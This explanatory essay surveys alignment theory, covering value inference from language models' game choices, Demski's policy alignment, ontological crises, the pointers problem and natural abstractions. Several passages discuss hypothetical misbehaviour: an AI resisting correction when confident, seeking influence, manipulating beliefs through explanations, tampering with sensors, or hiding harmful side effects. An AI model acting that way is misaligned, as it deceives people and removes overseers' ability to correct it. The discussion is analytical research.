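The recovered values matched the instructions fairly well. Across 23 sets of instructions, the correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the resource game. But the exact estimates were less reliable. For models instructed to care only about the environment, the average estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the resource game. Intended weights of one third and one half on money produced almost the same estimates, 0.47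 and 0.48.

Without any instructions, the models seemed to have different values depending on how the researchers measured them. In 15 choice tests, ten established and five designed for the study, all three models gave their own payoff and their partner's about equal weight, but in the games they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. The difference persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning alone can't explain it.

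Fitting both values and errors also predicted unseen choices better than assuming the intended values and fitting only the errors. Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly.

Success in a new game is a good reason to reject the first row of Alice's table, because a reward for "whatever the model does" in one game can't be used to predict behaviour in another. But it gives no reason to reject the mirror image, since a planner that reverses all its rewards would carry over just as well. Abels and colleagues exclude the mirror image by assumption. Their equations don't allow a model to favour actions with lower utility, or to give money or the environment a negative weight. They also start from a prior that favours good decision-making, so an ambiguous choice tends to count as a preference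 rather than an error.

Abels and colleagues take the models' beliefs as given. The prompt gives each model the exact rule its partner will follow, and they assume that the model expects the partner to follow it. Against an unknown partner, a low contribution could mean that a model is selfish or that it expects the partner to give nothing. They warn that such expectations could then distort the estimated preferences. They also say that estimating preferences and errors together does not prove there is only one way to separate them.

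Experimenters can collect evidence about people's expectations separately from evidence about their values. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people alternate between choosing how to divide payoffs with another player and predicting how someone else would choose. The other player couldn't respond, so people could choose without beliefs about what she would do. Their choices therefore provided evidence about their values, and their predictions about their beliefs.

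Choosers disliked being ahead of the other player more than they disliked being behind, but predictors initially expected the reverse. An observer who assumed that people expect others to be like themselves would have got the predictors' beliefs wrong. Even by assuming that predictors update their beliefs by conditioning, Stanley and colleagues couldn't completely separate beliefs from mistakes. When someone's predictions were erratic, there were too few data to tell whether she was making errors or thought the other player was unpredictable.

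## Whose beliefs an AI should act on, from 2018

Suppose researchers overcame these difficulties and learned a person's utility function exactly. An AI could then discard her beliefs along with her mistakes and pursue her values using its own forecasts. Abram Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, argues that such an AI could still fail her. He wrote the essay after Stuart Armstrong challenged him to support this claim with examples. Demski proposes instead that the AI judge its behaviour by the person's beliefs and values together, an idea that came out of a conversation with Andrew Critch.

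### Two rules for choosing a policy

Suppose an AI must decide whether to carry out a plan for someone who values success at 100, failure at −50 and doing nothing at 0. She gives the plan a 10 per cent chance of success, so its expected utility by her beliefs is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35. The AI gives it an 80 per cent chance, so by the AI's beliefs it is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70. Both calculations use her utility function, but the first favours doing nothing and the second favours carrying out the plan.

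To state the rules in general, write *P* for the person's probabilities, *M* for the machine's and *U* for the person's utility function. Let *e* stand for everything the AI has observed and worked out by the time it must act, and let *R*(*e*) = *a* mean that it takes action *a* in that situation. A value-learning AI picks the action with the highest value of

Σ *M*(*s* | *R*(*e*) = *a*) × *U*(*s*).

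Under policy alignment, it picks the action with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*s* | *R*(*e*) = *a*) × *U*(*s*).

Each sum covers every complete way the world could be, *s*, and the vertical bar means "given that". Like UDT, both rules evaluate in advance what the AI would do in situation *e*. Demski makes his value learner updateless so that nobody can blame its failures on updating. He also modeled his own rule, policy alignment, on UDT. UDT prevents conflicts between an agent and its future self by judging everything from one fixed prior. Policy alignment similarly prevents conflicts between a person and her AI by judging the AI's actions from her point of view.

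The policy-alignment sum is Jeffrey's value for the event "the AI does *a* in situation *e*", calculated from the person's own prior and utility function. A Jeffrey-Bolker rotation doesn't change how she ranks these events, so the AI makes the same choice whichever prior-utility pair it extracts.

In value learning, the rotation changes *U* but leaves the AI's probabilities alone, so nothing cancels. Here is the plan before and after a rotation that multiplies her probability of each world by 1 + 0.01 × *U*(*s*), divides the utility of that world by the same amount, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

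| | Original pair | Rotated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability of success | 10% | 31% |
| Utility of success | 100 | 50 |
| Utility of failure | −50 | −100 |
| Worth of the plan by her own probabilities | −35 | −54 |
| Worth if an AI gives success 80% | 70 | 20 |
| Worth if an AI gives success 50% | 25 | −25 |

She prefers doing nothing under both pairs, but an AI that gave the plan an even chance of working would carry it out with one set of utilities and not with the other.

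Demski gives the example of an agent that cares only about love and seems to ignore all evidence that love isn't real. We could describe it as almost certain that love is real, or as not caring what happens if it isn't. Both descriptions fit the same behavior. Demski and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the combination of probability and utility "probutility", and policy alignment requires an AI to learn only this combination.

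This advantage depends on the form of the rule. Demski allows that a person may reason causally, asking what the AI's policy would cause rather than what it would be evidence of. A rotation can change how she ranks policies, because it changes her probabilities for background facts by an amount that doesn't generally match the change in utilities. An AI serving such a person might still have to separate her beliefs from her values.

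### A bet on the digits of pi

Demski's first example uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices reliably, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega explains this after the coin has landed tails.

Someone who updates on the result will refuse, since paying now costs her $100 and brings her nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. UDT therefore recommends paying.

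The same problem can use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with even counting as heads and odd as tails. The person knows at most a hundred digits of pi, so to her the digit is equally likely to be even or odd. Her AI came with a database of the first million digits, which shows that this one is odd. The database is part of the AI's prior, so that prior already rules out the $10,000. By the AI's probabilities, a policy of paying is worth −$100, so it refuses. By hers, the policy is worth $4,950, so she would want the AI to pay. If Omega approaches her instead, the AI may try to stop her from paying, even though it knows exactly what she values and has made no calculation errors.

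Rohin Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, disagreed with the essay but said he had most likely misunderstood it. In the essay's comments, he asked why an AI that can foresee a loss shouldn't prevent it. Demski answered that the case for paying requires both Omega and whoever judges the policy to be uncertain about the digit. If the person knew from her own prior that Omega was going to ask for money, she would have no reason to pay either. The right policy therefore depends on whose prior we use, but this won't persuade anyone who already thinks that paying is a mistake.

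Demski offered another problem for such readers. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the contents, and $10 if it predicts that the AI will take everything. The AI's database includes a short proof of what Omega does. A value-learning AI treats the amount in the box as settled. Everything is more than half, so it takes everything and gets $10. A person without the proof would expect $500 from a policy of taking half and $10 from a policy of taking everything, so she would want the AI to take half.

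Another reader thought the example was confused. Omega's action depends on the AI's policy, so a proof of what Omega does would also determine what the AI does, leaving it nothing to decide. If the prior didn't contain the proof, a value learner with a good decision theory could get the $500 too.

Demski replied that an AI might know Omega's prediction without realising what this implies about its own behaviour, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. He agreed that removing the proof from the AI's prior would help. But then somebody has to decide what else to remove, and an AI with too little in its prior can't work out what its policies would lead to. He suggested using the person's prior because it is a natural place to stop.

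### A prior that is too broad

An AI can go wrong if we remove too much of the information it starts with. Demski considers an updateless value learner with a universal prior, which begins with almost none. That prior may give extra weight to worlds simpler than ours, whose inhabitants may be able to predict the AI's policy. They could offer a bargain in which the AI pursues their goals on Earth and they, in their own world, do whatever the person would value.

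Suppose the AI's prior gives worlds like ours a weight of 0.01 and the simpler world a weight of 0.05. Suppose also that a world run according to the person's values is worth 100 to her, and any other world is worth 0. Keeping Earth for her is then worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, and accepting the bargain is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the AI hands over Earth. It can see that it is on Earth, but an updateless agent never reduces the weight of the other world.

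Demski doesn't think this particular bargain is likely, but he finds it plausible that a universal prior gives some strange world enough weight to make such a bargain possible. Policy alignment avoids the problem if the person's prior gives such worlds almost no weight. Demski points out that the AI should accept the bargain if she would approve of it. An AI that updated on seeing Earth would have no reason to accept, so this case counts only against updateless value learners.

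### When the machine's opinion is evidence

Demski's remaining example doesn't depend on UDT. In it, an AI expects a plan to have good consequences, the people it serves expect bad ones, and there is no time to find out who is right. Demski says the value-learning AI will carry out the plan, while the policy-aligned one won't, because people wouldn't want it to.

His own formula can give a different answer for the plan from the start of this section. The person values the plan at −35 before she considers what the AI's endorsement implies. Under policy alignment, the AI has to work out whether she would like the policy "carry out the plan if your analysis comes out in favour", which depends on how often she thinks the AI's analysis is right.

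Suppose she thinks the AI would endorse a good plan 80 per cent of the time and a bad plan 4 per cent of the time. The policy then leads to success with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and to failure with probability 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. It is worth 0.08 × 100 − 0.036 × 50 = 6.2 to her, compared with 0 for never acting, so she wants the AI to go ahead.

Conditioning on the endorsement gives the same result. She thinks a good plan is 20 times more likely to be endorsed than a bad one, so the endorsement raises her odds of success from 1:9 to 20:9. Her probability of success is therefore 69 per cent, and the plan is worth about 53 to her.

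If she trusts the AI less, she may want it to do nothing. With endorsement rates of 80 per cent for good plans and 40 per cent for bad ones, for example, the policy is worth 0.08 × 100 − 0.36 × 50 = −10. The plan is worth doing when its odds of success are better than 1:2. They start at 1:9, so an endorsement has to be at least 4.5 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one. The rotated pair gives the same threshold, because her odds then start at 4:9 and have to reach 2:1.

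The two rules therefore disagree about the plan only if she trusts the AI too little. A record of its past advice would help us judge whether her distrust is reasonable. If the AI endorsed 40 of 50 plans that turned out well and 2 of 50 that turned out badly, a factor of 20 seems fair. But those plans may all have been small, and this one may be larger. She may also suspect that the AI favours plans that give it more influence. If most such plans are bad for her, its endorsement could even be a reason to think worse of a plan.

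Demski's later research is about this kind of trust. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he wants to clarify when people can justifiably trust an AI, starting with the already difficult case of an agent that trusts itself. He warns that generalising from observations of intelligent agents is hard because they can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often deliberately. This is a reason to be careful with records like the one above.

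Philosophers have studied when it makes sense to let someone else's probabilities guide our decisions. One traditional answer is to adopt an expert's probabilities exactly, but this fails for modest experts. Suppose Bob is the expert but is only 80 per cent sure that he is. Someone who learned that he was the expert and copied all his opinions would have to be both certain of his expertise and only 80 per cent sure of it.

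A weaker standard allows for modesty. If a person learns that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least a certain number, her own estimate should be at least that number too. If there are finitely many possible worlds, she meets this standard for every quantity exactly when she would rather have all her decisions made with the expert's probabilities and her own utilities. She also meets it exactly when she expects the expert to be at least as accurate as she is, by any score that rewards honest reports.

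The person in our example does not trust the AI that much. When its estimate of the plan's worth is 70, hers is 53. But to hand over this one decision, she only needs to think the plan is worth more than nothing when the AI endorses it. Trusting the AI with all her decisions would be a much stronger commitment. It would also bring back the original problem, because the AI would combine its own probabilities with her utilities, and somebody would have to choose which of her possible utility functions it should use.

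Her trust may also be misplaced. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour, and argue that people infer how far to trust an AI. Policy alignment uses the trust a person actually has, so if months with a charming but unreliable assistant have convinced her that it is hardly ever wrong, the rule lets it carry out plans she should have rejected.

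### Lottery numbers and imitation

Shah's strongest objection concerns an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers. It may have found them with a simulation too complicated to explain before the draw. If the person doesn't know that the AI has the numbers, she may not want it to buy a ticket. Shah thought it should buy one anyway.

Demski's answer depends on what the person thinks of the AI's judgement. If she expects the AI to be right when it is confident about lottery numbers, she will like the policy of buying tickets then, so a policy-aligned AI will buy. If she thinks it tends to be overconfident about lotteries, she has no reason to want the ticket.

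She needs little confidence in the AI to want it to buy a ticket. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and could win $1 million, and she values money in proportion to the amount. The ticket is worth buying if its chance of winning is above 1 in 500,000, so she will want the AI to buy it even if she thinks there is only 1 chance in 100,000 that the AI can predict the draw. The objection is more serious when mistakes are expensive. If the AI plans to spend all her savings on tickets, she will probably want it to stop, and if it can in fact predict the draw, she will miss out on the winnings under policy alignment.

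Demski accepts this drawback because the person can't tell such an AI from a deluded one. He thinks it's unreasonable to build an AI that acts on its own confidence no matter how unreliable people think it is. He also points out that it would not be very "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. A value-learning AI that is sure of its plan can always resist people if it thinks they are opposing the plan irrationally. A policy-aligned AI can think just as highly of the plan and still give way, because people want to be able to stop it. Demski admits this isn't guaranteed, since the AI could conclude that people don't want it to give way.

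Shah agreed that an AI that maximised a person's true utility function probably wouldn't be corrigible, but in theory he did not see this as a flaw. He thought corrigibility was an easier target, not a necessary part of alignment. In practice he favoured something like Demski's approach, because learning a utility function is hard and errors could be catastrophic.

Shah also suggested, while calling this a strawman, that Demski was recommending imitation instead of inverse reinforcement learning. An AI that plays only the chess moves its owner would have chosen can't play better than she does. Shah expected an AI to outperform people by predicting better than they do, but policy alignment seems to forbid the AI from using its own predictions.

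Demski replied that the AI can do things the person would never have thought of. It has more computing power, so it can search through many more plans and find one that is better by her own probabilities and utilities. If she trusts some algorithm's forecasts more than her own, she would prefer the AI to use those forecasts, so under policy alignment it does. He gives the example of a manager who can state her day-to-day problems precisely and trusts the AI's planning program to solve them. If she suspected that the program would meet the stated requirements but cause other problems, the AI wouldn't use it.

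One reader doubted that such an AI could even give her the answers. She may think it would be good to hear the right answer, but the AI has to output specific words, which are probably wrong by her current beliefs. If we let the AI treat "give the right answer" as a single action, we could equally let it treat "do the right thing" as one, which would remove the safeguard.

Demski promised a proof that the AI could do what he claimed. His formula already suggests a reply. The situation *e* includes the fact that the AI's search produced this string. If the manager trusts the search, she thinks the string is probably right, although she would have given it almost no chance beforehand. The same reasoning made her approve of a plan the AI endorsed.

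Shah saw a danger in relying on explanations. If an AI explains its plan and the person then approves, the explanation has changed her beliefs, so the AI could satisfy her beliefs by manipulating them. The rule gives some protection because it uses her beliefs from before the conversation, and under those she would probably welcome an honest explanation and object to a misleading one. But she has to be able to tell the two apart, which gets harder as the subject gets more difficult.

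### Is the prior part of the target?

Shah also thought that all of Demski's examples were of an AI pursuing the right goal badly. He took them to show that optimising a utility function is hard even when we know what it is. He would consider the problem solved if we could somehow give an AI the true utility function and a prior that matched the actual universe, even if the AI couldn't justify its beliefs to anyone.

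Demski accepted part of this. No AI can see the consequences of its actions directly, so it has to maximise expected utility, which can be a poor stand-in for utility if the prior is bad. But he was using "aligned" in a different sense. If an AI's beliefs happened to be perfect but it couldn't show people why, they might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. Demski wants an AI that people have good reason to trust, and a prior that is right by luck doesn't give them that reason. Shah found his own definition just as reasonable, though he didn't think anyone could build an AI to meet it.

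Demski also appealed to the rotation, which makes him doubt that there is a true utility function apart from a prior. This argument doesn't apply in Shah's ideal case, where the AI knows exactly which world each action leads to. The AI then has nothing to average and picks the action that leads to the best world. Every pair produced by a rotation ranks individual worlds in the same order, so they all lead the AI to the same action. In both columns of the table above, for example, success is better than doing nothing and failure is worse. Which utility function the AI has extracted matters only when the AI is uncertain about the outcome, and it matters less as the AI's forecasts become more certain. Real plans are uncertain, so Demski's point still applies to them.

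The lottery example also made Shah doubt that the distinction between beliefs and values is merely conventional. He suggested that probabilities change with new information and idealised utilities don't. But this is true of every pair of probabilities and utilities, so we can use it to identify which half of a pair is the prior, but not which pair is the person's own.

### What the AI would have to know about her

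Demski raised several problems with his own proposal. The most obvious is that people's beliefs are often poor. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because an updateless agent mostly acts as if it had learned from its observations. The AI uses the person's prior but combines it with everything the AI has seen. If the person could come to believe almost anything given enough evidence, the flaws in their prior do limited harm.

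However, people's beliefs are also incoherent. Someone may think a flight is safe when she books it and dangerous when she boards, without having learned anything in between. No single probability distribution describes her beliefs, so the AI has to decide which of her opinions are real and which are errors. Demski acknowledges that an AI learning values has to do the same with utilities, and Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies to both.

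Some policies may be too large for a person to have any opinion about. The AI may be acting on a huge stream of data, some of it meaningless to people, and she can't say what she would want it to do for every possible stream. Demski suggests that the AI could instead choose among short descriptions of its policy. But a description written as a computer program might be just as hard for her to follow, and nobody has said what would make a simpler description accurate. Another reader worried that judging policies would be cruder than judging outcomes, and so easier for a powerful optimiser to exploit.

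The AI also needs beliefs of its own, because it can't read *P* and *U* directly and has to estimate them. Demski considers this less dangerous than letting the AI act on its own forecast. If it knows that people would strongly oppose a plan, it won't carry the plan out, however good the plan looks. It would do something they oppose only if it were wrong about the people themselves.

Such an error could still be serious. In the example, the person wants the plan if she thinks good plans are 20 times as likely to be endorsed as bad ones, and opposes it if she thinks they are only twice as likely. An AI that overestimated her trust would go ahead with a plan worth about −23 to her, believing she approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses part of this estimation problem. It proposes interpreting evaluators' feedback by modelling what they believe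 about an AI's behaviour, and works out when their values remain ambiguous.

Demski considered whether we could leave the choice of rule to a value learner. If people want an AI to act on their beliefs, that preference might show up in their utility function, and the AI would then turn itself into a policy-aligned one. He suspected this wouldn't happen, but he wasn't sure.

### Choosing a prior

Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", was puzzled that Demski had left out what he saw as the main consideration. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, an AI should use its greater intelligence to find the correct prior and act on it. If they measure how much a person cares about each world, the AI should perhaps learn that person's prior. Dai said he was too confused about his own prior to want an AI to adopt it uncritically.

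Demski replied that someone this uncertain would change his mind a lot after hearing good philosophical arguments. An AI acting on that person's prior would take this into account, and might work hard to find such arguments. But Demski also said that he believed in policy alignment only as far as he believed in UDT, and he did not fully believe in UDT. He saw no good reason to permanently lock in the current prior of a person, or the current state of any other reasoner.

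The plan shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the AI reached its 80 per cent by starting from even odds of success and then finding evidence that favours success by 4 to 1. If it acts on its own prior, the plan is worth 70 and the AI goes ahead. Going ahead assumes that even odds were a better starting point than the person's 1:9, which the AI's evidence can't show. It also assumes that the AI has extracted the utility function that belongs with her real beliefs.

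Adding the same evidence to the person's prior changes her odds from 1:9 to 4:9. She then gives the plan a 31 per cent chance of success, which makes it worth about −4 to her, so the AI should not carry it out. Here, most of the disagreement comes from their different priors. If the AI had started from her 10 per cent and found evidence that favoured success by 36 to 1, it would also have reached 80 per cent, but she would have had good reason to agree with it. If the AI reports only its conclusion, she can't tell these two cases apart.

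Her prior may contain a mistake. Perhaps she would have given the plan a 25 per cent chance if she hadn't misread a report. The AI's evidence would then move her odds from 1:3 to 4:3, so the plan would have a 57 per cent chance of success and be worth about 36, and the AI should go ahead. Coherent extrapolated volition would require many corrections of this kind. An AI that decided for itself which of her unusual opinions were mistakes could correct her until she agreed with it.

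A universal prior belongs to neither of them, which may make it look fairer, but the chance it gives the plan could still depend on the choice of programming language, as with Bigfoot. Nobody has time to gather the evidence that might make that choice unimportant.

The remaining option is to wait. One reader said that if he had to build something immediately, he would choose an AI that maximised human utility according to its own beliefs but asked for clarification whenever policy alignment would lead to a very different choice. A value-learning AI might ask anyway, since people like to be involved in big decisions about their future.

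If a reliable test of the plan is available, the AI and the person should both want it at any cost below 10. By her prior, the test offers a 10 per cent chance of discovering a plan worth 100. By the AI's probabilities, it removes a 20 per cent risk of losing 50. They can agree to the test without settling whose prior is better or which utility function is hers.

Demski ruled out waiting by stipulating that the AI has to decide immediately. An AI that waits is also assuming that nothing much will go wrong in the meantime. If the AI wants to open a dam's floodgates tonight and the engineers don't, leaving the gates shut until morning means acting on the engineers' belief that the dam will hold.

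## Values about things that exist only in a person's picture of the world, 2011 to 2025

In the examples so far, people and machines disagreed about how likely various worlds were, but they described those worlds in the same terms. The nurse and her AI both knew what it meant for her to stay or go. People also value things they can't observe directly, such as a friend's happiness or the health of a forest. These are quantities in a person's own model of the world, and a more accurate model may not contain them, in which case the person's utility function has no inputs. Values therefore depend on beliefs in a second way, and this would remain true even if we knew which pair of prior and utility function a person had.

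### Replacing the model

An ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. Suppose we build a machine to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. We then replace the machine's classical model of physics with a quantum one, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. The machine now predicts better but can't measure how well it is meeting its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis.

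The builders could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which keep the same form when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the builders want the room itself to be warm, and a machine whose goal depends only on the readings may tamper with its sensors.

His own method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one. For a new state *s*, the translation gives a probability φ(*t* | *s*) to each old state *t*. The utility of the new state is then the average

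*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*(*t*).

To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a translation in the opposite direction and adjusts both until either model can be used in place of the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The models should also predict the same observations for the machine. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and a program searches for the translations with the smallest total.

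De Blanc tried this on a machine that can move left or right along a corridor and whose goal is to be at the right end. The machine first believes the corridor has four cells, then learns there are five. The third column below shows the utilities he found. The last column shows the result of applying his translation to a different goal, being in the third of the original four cells.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if it values the right end | Utility if it values the third old cell |
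|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The machine still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal, being in the third of four cells, is harder to translate. That cell is one step from the right end and two steps from the left, but in the longer corridor those descriptions fit two different cells. The translation gives full value to the cell one step from the right end and half value to the middle cell, which is two steps from the left. The machine can stand still only at the ends, so it has to keep stepping out of the full-value cell. In the old corridor it had no preference about which way to step, but in the new one it would step left, because the middle cell has half value.

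De Blanc notes that we can translate from one model to the other and back and end up nearly where we started. This is true for the ends of the corridor, but a round trip from the new middle cell returns there only 28 per cent of the time. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires everything the machine used to believe about how the corridor works, so someone who had extracted only the utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1 could not carry them over to the new model.

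### Valuing what nobody observes

De Blanc's problem arises when a machine changes its own picture of the world, and Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes a similar difficulty for an AI that serves a person. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers but never observes. We see light, for example, and infer trees, cars and other people's moods from it. A woman who wants her friend to be happy isn't satisfied with believing that he is. She can also fail to get what she wants without ever finding out. If she pays to have her name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft leaving the solar system, someone might remove the plaque just before launch.

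Wentworth models a person as maximising expected utility under her own probabilities, where utility depends on the variables in her own model of the world. An AI meant to help her can use her model and predict no better than she does, or use its own model, in which the things she values may not exist. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in hers, and to define "correspond".

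Some obvious shortcuts for learning a person's values fail. If the AI shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them, it may conclude that she minds mass graves only when they appear in the news. If it asks her to rank its actions instead, she has to predict their effects, and some actions may not fit her model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a medieval doctor's.

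Her own choices are also incomplete evidence of her values. Wentworth points out that she never needs to work out how good the whole world is. If her utility is a sum with one term for each person's happiness, she can ignore every term that her decision doesn't affect. We therefore can't learn from her choices how she values people she can't affect, though a powerful AI might affect all of them.

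### A wood with two kinds of health

Suppose a woman owns a wood and wants it to be healthy. She thinks of health as a single condition and judges it by how thick the canopy is and how much birdsong she hears. The AI's model contains no such condition. It tracks how fast the trees grow and how many species live there, which depend on different things. In every wood she has known, the two scores have been nearly equal. After a storm, the AI considers two plans:

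| | Growth | Variety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant spruce | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| Let the wood reseed itself | 40 | 80 | 60 |

The AI should plant spruce if "health" means growth, but let the wood reseed itself if it means variety or the average of the two. All three translations fit her past judgements about equally well, because growth and variety have almost always gone together.

She can get an answer from her own model, which treats canopy and birdsong as two readings of one hidden quantity, the health of a wood. If she trusts them equally, she will estimate the health of the two woods at about 55 and 60 and prefer to let hers reseed. If she trusts the canopy twice as much as the birdsong, her estimates will be about 67 and 53, and she will prefer the spruce. Her preference therefore depends on how reliable she thinks each sign is, which is part of her prior about the world.

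Neither estimate measures anything in the AI's model. If the owner learned that growth and variety are separate, she might decide that only variety had ever mattered to her. In the nurse's case, an AI could avoid trouble by keeping the nurse's prior and adding its own evidence. That helps less here, because if the owner's prior contains no worlds in which health divides into growth and variety, no evidence can lead her to one.

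### What Demski distinguishes

Readers took Wentworth's essay to be about several different things. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates five problems:

- Amplified values: people can't evaluate options well enough for a machine simply to optimise their evaluations, and it is unclear what a better evaluation by the same values would be.
- Compressed pointers: nobody can write out human values in full, so builders need something short that will lead a machine to learn them.
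- Identifiability: many different values fit the same behaviour, as Armstrong's work shows.
- Ontology mismatch: even an AI that knew a person's beliefs and values exactly couldn't directly optimise values stated in terms its own model lacks.
- Manipulation: an AI that is still unsure what people value may have a reason to make their values easier to satisfy.

All five matter because of Goodhart's law, the observation that an approximate measure of what we want tends to become a bad guide once somebody optimises it hard. Demski thinks Wentworth's main subject was ontology mismatch, mixed with amplified values.

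His own example is depression. People talk about it as a hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. In his example, people want to eliminate depression but can't keep track of all the links between symptoms, while an AI understands every link but has no concept of depression. The AI shouldn't just convince them that depression has been cured, and it shouldn't fall back on their cruder model either.

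Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good one, in which case he would like the AI to fail gracefully instead of using the best bad translation. He proposes that the AI use models that people believe track the things they care about. For example, people could come to believe that an eminent psychiatrist, or an AI, judges depression better than they do. They must expect the AI's estimates to match the truth, because if they only wanted its estimates to match their own, it could succeed by fooling them.

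Policy alignment requires only that the owner of the wood expect good results from the AI's policy. She needn't think that anything inside the AI tracks health. Because she evaluates the policy entirely with her own model, nobody has to translate her values. Demski adds that people's own standards might even require the AI to drop a concept like depression and restate their values without it.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy agrees, in a review posted under Wentworth's essay, that the AI should use both the person's prior and utility function. Like Demski, she thinks such an AI could still outperform the person, because it has other ways to observe and act, including access to a programmable computer.

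An AI could also learn the person's model alongside its own, using hers to understand her goals and its own to make predictions. Any translation between them would require learning both, and doing so would solve part of the problem. In the example, the AI would know that she would put the health of the spruce wood at 55. But it would still be predicting her estimate, which it could also raise by playing recorded birdsong. To do what she wants, it has to know what her estimate refers to, and it can't learn that just from having both models.

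### How people go on when a concept fails

Perhaps the person can say what to do. People have often carried on after finding that something they valued wasn't real or wasn't what they thought. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. Demski's first, easy answer is that nobody then needs to worry about the ghosts' happiness. He makes the case harder by imagining a society in which people justify honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives by appealing to the wishes of their ancestors' ghosts.

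Even this causes no trouble if a person's beliefs already include how she would respond to learning that ghosts don't exist. She might keep her values and drop the explanation. She might give up the values she had justified by ghosts and keep only pleasures such as dancing. Or she might work out which values she would have come to hold anyway. If one of these is her settled response, the AI can learn it. One reader thought most cases would be like this, because a man who protects his family probably has many reasons besides ghosts.

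The hard case is someone who doesn't trust her own response. She can predict that she would end up believing something, but she wouldn't want an AI to treat whatever that was as her true values. She would need help to think it through. Demski considers this the essence of ontology mismatch.

Kosoy tries to build the settled responses into the theory. She treats a person as a learner who starts with a prior over detailed models and a looser model in which the person's values are defined. Each detailed model has a map back to the loose one, much like de Blanc's translation, so the utility function applies to all of them. The owner of the wood could then value "health" without deciding what it consists of.

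This is a good answer to the claim that values defined in a false model must be meaningless. But the loose model never changes, so a person whose loose model included ghosts would always have to interpret something as a ghost. The AI also needs a way to choose between maps. One map might equate health with growth and another with variety, so the AI has to know how she would interpret a world she has never considered. She can carry her values into a new model, but an AI can use them there only if it has also learned her prior over such models.

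### Whether different minds share concepts

Translation would be easy if people and machines tended to arrive at the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against this "natural abstraction hypothesis", describes it as the claim that many kinds of minds will converge on certain summaries of the world that are useful for prediction. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite some evidence for convergence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concepts before they hear the words. Neural networks seem to contain concepts that people recognise, and engineers can often merge parts of different networks.

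Wentworth and Lorell also prove when a concept is guaranteed to carry over. Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a latent variable that explains the whole connection between the parts, so that once we know its value, one part gives no further information about the other. The person's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whichever such variable the AI uses, if and only if we could work out her variable from either part alone. Anything we can work out from either part alone is information the parts share, and all shared information has to pass through the AI's variable. The condition is necessary because the AI could use either part as its variable, and the person's variable would then have to be a function of that part.

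Temperature is the standard example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, distant chunks are independent. The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this. If she knows one batch, her average uncertainty about the other's result is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines which side comes up more often in a batch to within about 0.12 bits.

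Such variables don't always exist, and the theorem assumes that the person and the AI already agree in their predictions about the two parts. The wood example shows another limit. In the woods the owner has known, canopy and birdsong each revealed health, so health was a function of the quantities in the AI's model. But several functions fit, because growth, variety and their average all gave nearly the same number. The theorem guarantees a translation for the woods the owner and the AI agree about, but the AI's plan would create a different kind of wood.

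Convergence also wouldn't make the AI care about the shared concept. One reader of Wentworth's essay suggested that an advanced AI would understand what people mean by their words, so they could tell it what they value. Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to make him press a button. If he promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design, the AI may understand exactly what he wants and still give him one with side effects he won't notice until later.

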